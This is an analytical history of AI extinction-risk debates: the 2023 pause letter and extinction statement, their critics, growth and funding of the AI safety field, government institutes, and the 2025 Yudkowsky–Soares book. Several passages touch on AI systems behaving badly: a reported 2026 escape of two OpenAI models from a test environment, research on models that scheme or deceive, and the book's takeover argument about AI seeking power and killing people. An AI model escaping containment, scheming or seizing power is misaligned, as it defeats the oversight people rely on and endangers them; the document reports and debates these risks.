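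Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, refused to sign. He later asked who would have stopped apart from the signers, who would have checked, and what China would have done. He also thought a pause could make things worse, because chips would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, a teenager's home computer might have the power of a data centre, and far more people could join the race. This is a good argument against a long halt, but it works poorly against a six-month one because chips would improve much less in that time. If the computing power a dollar buys doubled every two years, to use an invented rate, it would grow 32-fold in ten years but only about 1.2-fold in six months. The institute's staff similarly argued that foreign rivals could not catch up in so short a time.

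Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained that the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". He said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so it is unclear what the company would have had to stop.

### What the signers meant

More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time it became news. The institute counted 27,565 signatures on 5 May and eventually more than 30,000. Some of the earliest signatures were fake, because somebody shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters added other people's names. The institute then tightened its checks, but reporters were already asking about the fakes.

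The institute's staff had written the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits. The other signers saw it only when they were asked to sign. Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) emailed 143 early signers to find out what they thought. The students received 37 responses and interviewed 21 people for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023).

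A large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter warn about. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed but said he "disagreed with almost every line". Another signer had not read the whole letter. Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but signed because the famous names on the list would attract public attention.

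The signers worried more about disinformation, fraud, lost jobs, the power of a few companies, and people becoming attached to chatbots than about extinction. They shared a belief that companies did not understand the systems they were releasing. Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge would not just build it and let the public try it. He also described the problem behind Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces, that a system will optimise whatever goal people specify and nobody knows in advance what the result will be. Some did fear extinction. James Koppel, a software researcher, thought that even a 1% chance of it was reason enough not to build more powerful systems.

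Hardly anyone expected a pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer did. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, hoped the letter would help cautious companies justify their caution, and the roboticist Alan Winfield wanted to reach regulators. Juliet Floyd, a philosopher at Boston University, described her signature as an expression of "aspiration and solidarity", according to the university.

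Writing in *Wired*, the journalist Will Knight concluded from the study that relatively few signers were worried about "a looming threat to humanity", and MIT News repeated his conclusion. That is true of the people who replied, but only 37 of the 143 contacted did. The study does not say how many of the 37 had this fear, but if, for example, 30 of them did not, the share without it among all 143 could be anywhere from 21% to 95%. The students also contacted as many signers connected with MIT as they could, and they acknowledged that their sample was small and biased. Their interviews still show that signing this letter was poor evidence of a belief in AI existential risk, as signing the 2015 letter had been.

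Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, believed in the risk. He told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause. He mainly wanted to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down, because many were anxious but feared being called "Luddite scaremongers". Elon Musk, the best-known signer, had told a conference in June that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" and had wanted to put his opinion on record (Fortune, 2023).

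Signers were already saying much the same in the students' interviews, which took place mostly in April and early May, when the six months had barely begun. This suggests that Tegmark and Musk did not lower their aims only after the letter failed. The letter's wording is harder to reconcile with these lower aims, because it calls for an immediate pause and, if necessary, a government moratorium. An organisation that asks for something it does not expect to get may start a conversation, but it also gets companies used to refusing.

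### Yudkowsky in *Time*, and laughter at the White House

Nate Soares, the executive director of MIRI, signed the letter, but Yudkowsky did not because he thought it asked for too little. In his *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published the same week, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. If a country refused to join, he wanted others to be willing to destroy its data centres from the air. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that was necessary to prevent such runs.

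He defended these measures by saying that, under anything like current conditions, the most likely result of building a superhuman AI was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". If that is nearly certain, a small risk of nuclear war is the lesser danger, since some people would survive it. But somebody who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer in AI Impacts' surveys, and thinks ordinary regulation could lower it has much less reason to accept air strikes on another country's data centres.

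On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about both texts at a White House briefing. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), shows that he began with the letter. Jean-Pierre replied that the administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published the previous October, already addressed a number of the challenges. Doocy then read out Yudkowsky's line about everyone dying and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?" Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and complimented his delivery. "It sounds crazy. But is it?" he asked. She replied that there was "a comprehensive process in place", and she mentioned that process at least five times during the exchange.

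The laughter, famous among people who worry about AI, proves little, because Doocy had phrased his question as a joke and had just quoted the most extreme claim in the debate. Jean-Pierre's serious answer is more informative. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* lists the blueprint's five principles, which cover safe and effective systems, discrimination by algorithms, privacy, notice to users, and access to a human alternative. None is specifically about people losing control of an AI. She had answered the parts of the letter about ordinary harms and left out the rest, which was easy to do because the letter was so broad.

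### One sentence

David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, proposed that the second statement be a single sentence, because more people could agree on one sentence than on a long letter. The resulting 22-word statement calls for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

In *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, Meyer (2023) pointed out that many leading figures who had not signed the March letter signed this one. About 350 people had signed it when it was released. The two letters differed in almost every way that might affect who would sign.

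| | March letter | May statement |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 600 words, plus footnotes | 22 words |
| Dangers from AI | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| Request | A pause of at least six months, and new regulation | A "global priority", with no measures |
| Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None signed | All three signed |
| Verification of signers | Tightened after false names appeared | By email or personal contact |

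The May statement made the more alarming claim, but it was easier for a company to support because it did not require anyone to stop anything. It also gave critics less to dispute, since it proposed no six-month pause that they could call too short or say China would ignore.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Barto among the signers, as well as experts on pandemics, climate and nuclear weapons. Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the 2009 AAAI panel that wanted to reassure the public, also signed. No leader of Meta, where LeCun worked, had signed.

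The statement is too short to say how likely extinction is, when or how it might happen, or what to do about it. The press release's headline places the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but signers did not have to believe that, since governments can reasonably give priority to two dangers of very different sizes. Hassabis would have liked a second sentence about AI's benefits. He later explained that he signed because credible people needed to oppose the idea that there was no risk at all, and he said that nobody knew the probability, only that it was not zero.

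Within two days, the security expert Bruce Schneier had second thoughts about signing. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier (2023) expected people to see any new dangers long before they arrived. He quoted Rodney Brooks, who had joked that truly belligerent machines would come only after arrogant, annoying and grumpy ones. Schneier still thought catastrophic risk deserved attention, particularly from AI that controls physical machines, but he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

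A list of names mattered more to the organisers' purpose than an argument. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) describes a preamble to the statement about how difficult it can be to voice concern about AI's most severe risks. The organisers also wanted to create "common knowledge" that a growing number of experts took those risks seriously, according to Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction*.

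Many people can share a worry without it being common knowledge. Suppose half the researchers in a department are privately worried about AI, but each believes the others would laugh. They all keep quiet, and each takes the silence as confirmation. If a list of respected names appears, they can speak up without having changed their minds about AI, because they have learned that some of their colleagues are worried too. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, described the statement as a "coming out" for some industry leaders, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*. He said that even people in AI wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers".

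Some evidence supports this account. Karnofsky had met researchers who avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, half of respondents had already put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. The organisers could therefore reveal much existing concern without having to persuade anyone.

Officials responded differently too. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, shared the statement and wrote that his government was looking at it "very carefully". Jean-Pierre told reporters that the country had to mitigate AI's risks before it could seize the opportunities. The newsletter *AI #14* noted with relief that this time nobody at the White House laughed. The statement's wording and signers may partly explain the change, but there were other differences. Nobody asked Jean-Pierre about air strikes this time, and reporters had seen two more months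 of AI news, including Hinton's departure from Google.

### Whose interests the warnings served

Many critics thought the companies were warning about their own products because it benefited them. Salon (2023) quotes Natasha Lomas of TechCrunch, who said that executives' eagerness to publicise existential risk together revealed a lot about power in the industry. The science magazine Undark published an argument that far-off threats are convenient for AI companies, because dealing with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and pollution takes staff and money, whereas it is unclear what a company would have to do about extinction.

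A company can also benefit from rules against the danger. Suppose the rules require a $10 million licence for each model. A firm that spends $1 billion on a model could easily afford the licence, but a start-up with $5 million could not enter the market. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

The *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* adds that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build one, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. The companies could therefore benefit from talk of extinction whether it led to regulation that suited them or to no regulation at all.

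The critics' best evidence was that the heads of the three companies signed the extinction statement, which committed them to nothing, after refusing to sign the earlier letter, which would have delayed their work by six months. Musk did sign the earlier letter, but by July he had launched his own AI company, xAI. Still, commercial interests do not explain most of the signatures. Many of the signers were professors with no AI company to promote, and Hinton had just left one. Meta and Microsoft also had products to sell, yet Meta's leaders did not sign, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, largely dismissed the danger. If talk of extinction were simply good for business, one would expect more of the industry's leaders to have signed.

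Critics also objected to the beliefs of the people behind the March letter. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* links many of them to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. It also reports critics' claims that longtermism has roots in the eugenics movement. The letter's last footnote lists eugenics among the potentially catastrophic technologies that society has paused. Longtermism can hardly explain why people like Vardi, who told the students that "Doomsday is not upon us", signed the letter.

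These are objections to the source. They are good reasons to compare what executives say about regulation with what their companies lobby for, but Russell had made his argument about superintelligence years before OpenAI had a commercial chatbot.

### Were the products that powerful?

Some critics thought the letters advertised AI products by exaggerating their abilities. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* makes the point in its title. Sarah Myers West, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also said that companies were overhyping their products. AI Now Institute's *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause* includes her comments and notes that the US Federal Trade Commission had warned AI companies about false claims the month before. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* criticizes the March letter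 for offering rhetorical questions instead of an argument and giving no evidence that advanced language models posed an existential risk.

The complaint about evidence was largely fair. To support the claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", the letter cites two reports on GPT-4, one from OpenAI and one from researchers at Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI. The longer arguments about superintelligence appear only as titles in a footnote, so the letter itself does not explain why a better chatbot might escape human control.

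In their answers to questions, the institute's staff said that they might be wrong about how soon human-level AI would arrive, but that the consequences would be profound if they were right. They added that even people who thought it was all hype had reasons to worry. In 2022, for example, researchers had shown that a model for designing medicines could design chemical weapons.

GPT-4 could not do most people's jobs, but AI systems now do many tasks that it could not. This progress supports the forecast about capability in the institute's letter more than the view that AI was mostly hype, but it doesn't supply the argument about control that the letter lacked.

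Andrew Ng made a different criticism. In his newsletter piece *Existential Risk?*, he wrote that he respected many of the scientists who had signed the May statement but did not understand how AI could cause extinction, and he asked for a conversation about realistic risks. The organisers had left that explanation out of the statement to get everyone to sign.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

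Critics most often objected that both texts drew attention away from harm AI was already doing. Myers West said that a focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". Bender, quoted in the Columbia Journalism Review, compared the warnings to somebody shouting "Look a monster!" to hide data theft, bias and wasted energy, and recommended pulling off the mask, as in the cartoon Scooby-Doo.

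The organisers denied that people had to choose between risks. Hendrycks said societies could manage several at once, taking a "yes/and" rather than an "either/or" approach. The Future of Life Institute's staff noted that they had supported the European Union's AI Act and American action against misleading claims about AI.

The distraction argument differs from the three usual grounds for dismissal because it concerns the effects of talking about the risk. A person could accept every step of Yudkowsky's reasoning and still worry that publicising it would do harm. Torben Swoboda and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, treat it as one of three objections that were common in the media but had received little rigorous attention from academics. In outline, it goes like this:

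1. Talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms.
2. That attention would do more good if it went to present harms.
3. People should therefore talk less about extinction.

The second step depends on how likely extinction is, which the two sides dispute. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will reject this step, and someone who puts the chance at zero will accept it but already had enough reason to ignore the subject. The argument matters most to people in between, who think the risk is real but small, or who doubt that anyone can do much about it.

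The first step is a factual claim, and Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested part of it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments with more than 10,000 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed some people news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, others headlines about its immediate effects on society, and others headlines about its benefits, then asked about their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they saw.

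Hoes and Gilardi assigned the headlines at random, so the headlines, not the kind of people who read such news, must have caused the difference in worry about catastrophe. Reading a few headlines once is very different from months of coverage, though. More importantly, the experiment measured concern, and a person can be concerned about two things at once. But Senate committees, editors and foundations have limited hearings, front pages and grants, so they have to choose between subjects. An experiment on newspaper readers also cannot test the objection in Nature's editorial that doomsday talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

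Evidence about newspapers is limited, but in the Swedish study of opinion pieces, articles about short-term risks increased most after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that discussion of extinction did not crowd out everything else, though there might have been even more articles about present harms without the two letters.

Present harms could also have drawn attention away from the concerns of the letters' organisers. Jean-Pierre and the two senators whom Fox News quoted that week talked about rights, ethics, privacy or hearings, and none of them addressed whether people might lose control of AI.

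### After the letters

The six-month pause the institute had asked for did not happen. Albergotti observed in September 2023 that companies and consumers had instead adopted AI faster. A year after the letter, the institute complained of vast investments in training ever larger models. Professionals also continued to disagree after the two texts appeared. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, a British professional body for computing, had organised a counter-letter whose signers described AI as a force for good and not an existential threat to humanity.

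Tegmark nevertheless called the letter an overwhelming success for starting a conversation, and pointed to hearings in the US Senate. He was probably right that politicians found it easier to ask about the subject after a thousand experts had raised it, but he gave the letter too much credit for the hearings. By the end of March, Gary Peters, who chaired the Senate's Homeland Security committee, had already held one on AI and was planning a series. The White House had published its blueprint before ChatGPT came out. Governments later held summits and set up safety institutes, but the letters came so soon after GPT-4 that nobody can cleanly separate their influence from the technology's.

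In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, revived the idea of slowing down in an open letter. They signed it after two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger thezvi puts the number of signers at 1,224 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Their request addressed the problem Hassabis had raised when he refused to sign in 2023, since a pause that nobody can monitor depends on voluntary compliance.

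## People, money and institutions

The number of people working full time on AI safety rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. ChatGPT's release explains only part of this increase, because technical research was already growing about as fast before it, and a very rich donor had started funding such work nine months earlier. Governments opened institutes to study the danger in 2023, but in 2025 the British and American ones dropped the word "safety" from their names.

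### How many people work on AI safety

Both totals come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a post on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each were working on it. Two people who each give it half their time count as one. He had made a similar estimate in 2022.

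| | 2022 | 2025 | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Policy, governance and advocacy | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The wiki page *EA Forum* summarises the 2022 post and says the number of researchers was then growing by about 28% a year. At that rate, 300 people would have become 629 by 2025, slightly more than the 604 McAleese counted. But a curve he had fitted to his older data predicted only 484. Technical research therefore grew either a little slower or much faster than expected after ChatGPT, depending on the forecast.

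The fivefold rise in policy work is less certain. In McAleese's 2025 list, organisations that already existed at the end of 2022 account for 294 of the people in this group, nearly three times his estimate for 2022. Some of these organisations must have hired since, but he may also have counted more kinds of organisation in 2025. Still, his count of researchers who listed AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, which suggests that much of the growth was real.

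The list also gives each organisation's founding year. Of about 70 technical organisations, 23 started in 2021 or 2022 and 30 between January 2023 and September 2025, which is about the same number per year. The list doesn't show how staff numbers changed from year to year, because McAleese gives only one staff figure for each organisation. Counting all of an organisation's staff from its founding year would put all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers in 2021, including any hired in 2025. It would also give a total of 386 technical workers at the end of 2022, when McAleese's estimate at the time was 300.

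Readers who worked at the listed organisations told McAleese that some of his counts were too low and others too high. One reader at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley thought it had about 18 technical safety workers, not 10. Another, at a Cambridge institute with 25 people on the list, thought perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. More seriously, McAleese missed many Chinese groups, as well as people at universities and companies who work on safety without calling it that.

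### Papers and applicants

The number of AI safety papers rose much more sharply after ChatGPT than the number of staff did. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used an AI model to identify safety papers from the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019.

| Year | Safety papers | Share of all papers |
|---|---|---|
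| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 999 | 8.3% |

The share tripled in the three years before ChatGPT and rose sixfold in the three years after. The biggest jump came in 2024, about when one would expect, since a study takes months to do and conferences take months more to review it.

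Many of these papers have little to do with extinction. The largest groups are on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network (657 papers); training models to behave as intended (457); and making models resist inputs designed to fool them (298). Only 34 are about models that scheme or deceive. A company that sells a chatbot has a business reason to make it follow instructions and resist misuse, even if no one there worries about extinction.

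Most of the growth in safety papers came from outside the organisations that had long worried about AI. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 were linked to these organisations or their funders, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be checked. ChatGPT probably drew researchers to safety more by giving them something to study than by frightening them. That would fit AI Impacts' surveys, in which researchers' estimates of the danger hardly rose.

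A broader count shows no such acceleration. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, counts almost anything related to safety or security. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports that by this count the number of papers rose 315% between 2017 and 2022. ETO's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, gives a rise of 312% between 2018 and 2023. ETO found an unusually big jump in 2023, but safety was still only about 2% of AI research because the rest of the field was growing too.

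Far more people now want to work on AI safety than can find a place. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new researchers with mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). In summer 2022, it accepted a third of its applicants. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, wrote in *AI safety undervalues founders* (Kidd, 2025) that applications were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. At those rates, applications would grow nearly sixfold in three years, while the number of researchers would roughly double.

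MATS first took open applications in 2022, so its records are too recent to measure how fast interest was growing before ChatGPT. Some applicants may also be more interested in a well-paid job at an AI company than in preventing a catastrophe. Still, the gap suggests that by 2025 the field had a greater shortage of employers and money for salaries than of people who wanted to help.

### The FTX money

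Money is also a rival explanation for the change usually credited to ChatGPT. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) observed that ideas about existential risk from AI had recently entered the mainstream, and attributed the shift in 2022 partly to Sam Bankman-Fried. The founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, he was then a billionaire and had promised large sums to effective altruism.

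Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund launched in February 2022. It planned to give away at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly $1 billion, and said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). Fortune also reported that the fund's staff resigned in the second week of November, writing that it would probably be unable to honour many grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some university researchers never received the money they had been promised, while others were trying to return theirs before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by ABI (2023), a bankruptcy association's website.

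The timing is consistent with the fund having had some influence. Fourteen of the technical organisations on McAleese's list started in 2022, more than in any earlier year. One was the Center for AI Safety, which published the statement on extinction the following spring. Such groups were available when reporters and ministers wanted somebody to talk to. But nine others had started in 2021, before the fund existed, and at least $10 million of the fund's $160 million went to a start-up working on a vaccine rather than to AI.

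The money had also done little to make the public aware of the danger. Few Britons or Americans named AI as a likely cause of extinction in 2022, and awareness rose only after the money was gone. If the fund had been the main cause of the field's growth, hiring would probably have slowed sharply in 2023, but McAleese's figures show no such slowdown.

### Who pays now

Other donors have more than replaced FTX's funding. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, which also makes grants, lists what the main donors gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026.

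| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |

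The columns add up to about $570 million and $1.85 billion, but the second total is too high because Coefficient's billion is for catastrophic risks of all kinds, and some money is counted twice when one funder gives to another. Some of the money may also not be paid out. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by 1 November.

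Coefficient provided more than 70% of the 2025 total. In 2016, when Karnofsky first made AI a priority there, it gave about $7.5 million in grants for the subject. A field that relies this heavily on one donor could shrink quickly if the donor changed its mind, and researchers have a reason to avoid displeasing it.

ChatGPT did not obviously lead the established donors to give more. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn set up in 2019, gave $33 million in 2023, $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. The total rose in 2026 because Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main backer, contributed $29 million. Tallinn's own share was still $34 million. He had been worried about AI since at least 2011, long before ChatGPT was released.

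The AI boom has created a different problem because some of the new money comes from the industry the field is supposed to check. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is largely a stake in OpenAI. Astralis refuses donations from the major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient invests in some AI companies, but by default it passes the shares to a malaria charity, so that it has no financial interest in the policies it pays people to work on.

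### A community that trains and judges its own

Ahmed and colleagues focused on how the ideas keep spreading. They argued that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. According to Princeton CITP, the university centre where they worked, they examined four activities: web forums and careers advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

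One paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a club that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. She starts following online forums, decides to work on the risks of AI and takes a job building language models. In the evenings she reads safety papers that members of the same community have posted on those forums. The clubs, forums, research and jobs supply one another with people and ideas, and members who move into companies, universities and government take the ideas with them.

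The FTX Future Fund put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if human-level AI arrived by 2070, and offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate down to 7% or up to 35%. The prize illustrates both the strengths and the weaknesses of the system. Few institutions offer that much money for arguments that they are too worried, but a critic could win only by persuading the fund, whose staff had already chosen to work on the problem.

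Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe would also be true of economists or climate scientists, who train their successors, share assumptions and give each other prizes, so it is not evidence that the community is wrong about AI. But the community's agreement deserves less weight because people who learned the subject from the same forums have not reached their opinions independently.

### Too closed, or too open?

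People inside the field have made a similar complaint. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes researchers, funders and company staff in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who work in the same few buildings and often live with or date one another. Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' suspicion of the field to suspicion of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer also cites researchers who think studies of scheming AI could repeat a mistake of the 1970s, when scientists hoping to teach apes language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

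People who post research on LessWrong instead of submitting it for peer review usually defend the practice on grounds of speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time the most advanced models have changed. Peer review in computer science is also poor, and some overworked reviewers hand the job to ChatGPT. A result posted on LessWrong gets detailed comments within days.

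Speed is a good reason to publish online first, but not to avoid outside review altogether. When David Krueger, now at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers in 2023 why they did not publish at the usual venues, they gave several reasons other than speed. Some said they were too busy. Others said that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them, or that they did not know how to write such papers.

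Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the research Transformer was criticising. So the community sometimes funds its own critics, but those critics are not financially independent of it.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its main claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. With so small a sample, the true share of papers that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. The test is also harsh, because other people can hardly replicate a result before it has come out. Navaie did not run the same check on papers from other fields.

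Kidd's critics worried that the field was letting in too many people who did not share its original concern. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, one wrote that half of those finishing MATS could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd disagreed and said that fellows' technical ability had risen. Someone who had attended MATS twice, four cohorts apart, found some truth in the complaint but thought most fellows were very concerned about the risk.

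Recruiting can also backfire. Another commenter, who had helped with recruitment workshops for MIRI between 2018 and 2020, said the clearest effect he could remember having on anyone was on a participant who had seemed uninterested in AI safety. A few months later, the participant quit his job and went to OpenAI to make its models more capable.

Both complaints can be true, since a small group can control the funding and the forums while newcomers with other motives fill the jobs. Which seems more serious depends partly on what "AI safety" ought to mean. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that it should include all research aimed at reducing harm from AI, so that work on bias or privacy competes on its merits with work on catastrophe. They point out that the definition determines whom governments invite as experts.

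Much published research already fits the wider meaning of AI safety. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers. The most common subject was how models handle noisy or unusual data. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a machine would let people correct it. They warn that tying safety to extinction may put off people who doubt that extinction is likely. But a wider definition makes the field's growth a poorer measure of work on existential risk.

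### Governments take up safety, then drop the word

Governments' interest in catastrophic risk peaked at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, but even there they disagreed about what safety meant. Wang (2024) recounts in *Contesting AI Safety* that US vice-president Kamala Harris described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with faked explicit images, and asked, "is that not existential for her?"

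Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a term that lets different groups work together without agreeing on a definition. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 applied "safety" to issues ranging from civil rights to biological weapons. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, applied it mainly to models that might cause mass casualties, and the governor vetoed the bill. The word's vagueness helped get 28 countries to sign the Bletchley declaration, but it also meant that few of them had endorsed the concern about losing control of AI.

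Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes in 2023, and the European Union's AI Office followed in 2024. McAleese lists roughly 440 people at organisations founded after ChatGPT, 135 of them at these three bodies. The three are the clearest case of attention leading to new jobs, because no existing donor was funding them.

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The summits changed their name too, and the one in Paris that February was called the AI Action Summit. The new names reflected a greater interest in national security and economic growth, but they are a poor guide to what the institutes do. That September, McAleese still counted 75 people working on safety at the British institute, while the American centre had about 10. The British institute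 also runs the Alignment Project, a research fund of more than £27 million with money from OpenAI, Anthropic and several charities.

International promises became more specific in 2026, but fewer countries made them. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) that the signatories promised to warn one another of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limit on risk.

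Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). He cannot compel countries to join it. The United States and China signed the Bletchley declaration, which required almost nothing of them, but not the Paris Call.

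## The early argument in a mass-market book, 2025

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which presented a revised version of the early online argument to general readers. They kept its conclusion but changed their account of how an AI's goals would go wrong, and they asked governments to stop the AI development that Yudkowsky had once wanted to speed up. Few prominent critics relied on the argument that superintelligence was too far off to worry about. Most of the serious dispute was over whether disaster was nearly certain or just too likely to accept.

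Before the book, MIRI had already turned to raising the alarm, in about 2022, after focusing mainly on technical research since 2000, according to its fundraising appeal (MIRI, 2025). By then Yudkowsky had lost hope that the research would succeed. On 1 April 2022 he announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. ChatGPT came out eight months later, so it cannot have caused his despair, but it did mean that he had readers who had already used an AI chatbot.

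### What the book kept and what it changed

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with how companies make AI models. Engineers set up billions of numbers, called weights, and an automatic procedure adjusts them for months until the model performs well. Nobody can read the finished weights and tell how the model will behave, so the book describes such systems as "grown, not crafted".

The book next argues that training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as though it wants things. The chess program Stockfish protects its queen and lays traps because this helps it win, whether or not it feels anything. But a system may end up wanting something other than what its developers rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, but people came to crave things like ice cream.

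The rest of the argument is mostly the old one, that power is useful for almost any goal, that few goals are best served by keeping people alive, and that a superintelligence would win any conflict.

| | 2001–2008 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How people build AI | Programmers design it | Companies train it without understanding the result |
| How its goals go wrong | Designers choose the wrong goal, or their code pursues a different one | Training produces drives that nobody chose |
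| How it gets ahead | It improves itself, perhaps within days or weeks | It may do that, but could win without it |
| How many AIs | Probably one | One or thousands |
| Why people die | The AI is indifferent to them | The same |
| What to do | Solve Friendly AI, then build it | Stop, everywhere |

The last row shows the biggest reversal. In 2001, Yudkowsky marked both regulating AI and giving it up with a minus sign. He and Soares now want a treaty that bans research that could lead to superintelligence. International monitors would watch anyone who owned more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. Eight of these chips cost roughly $240,000, at about $30,000 each, and the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips.

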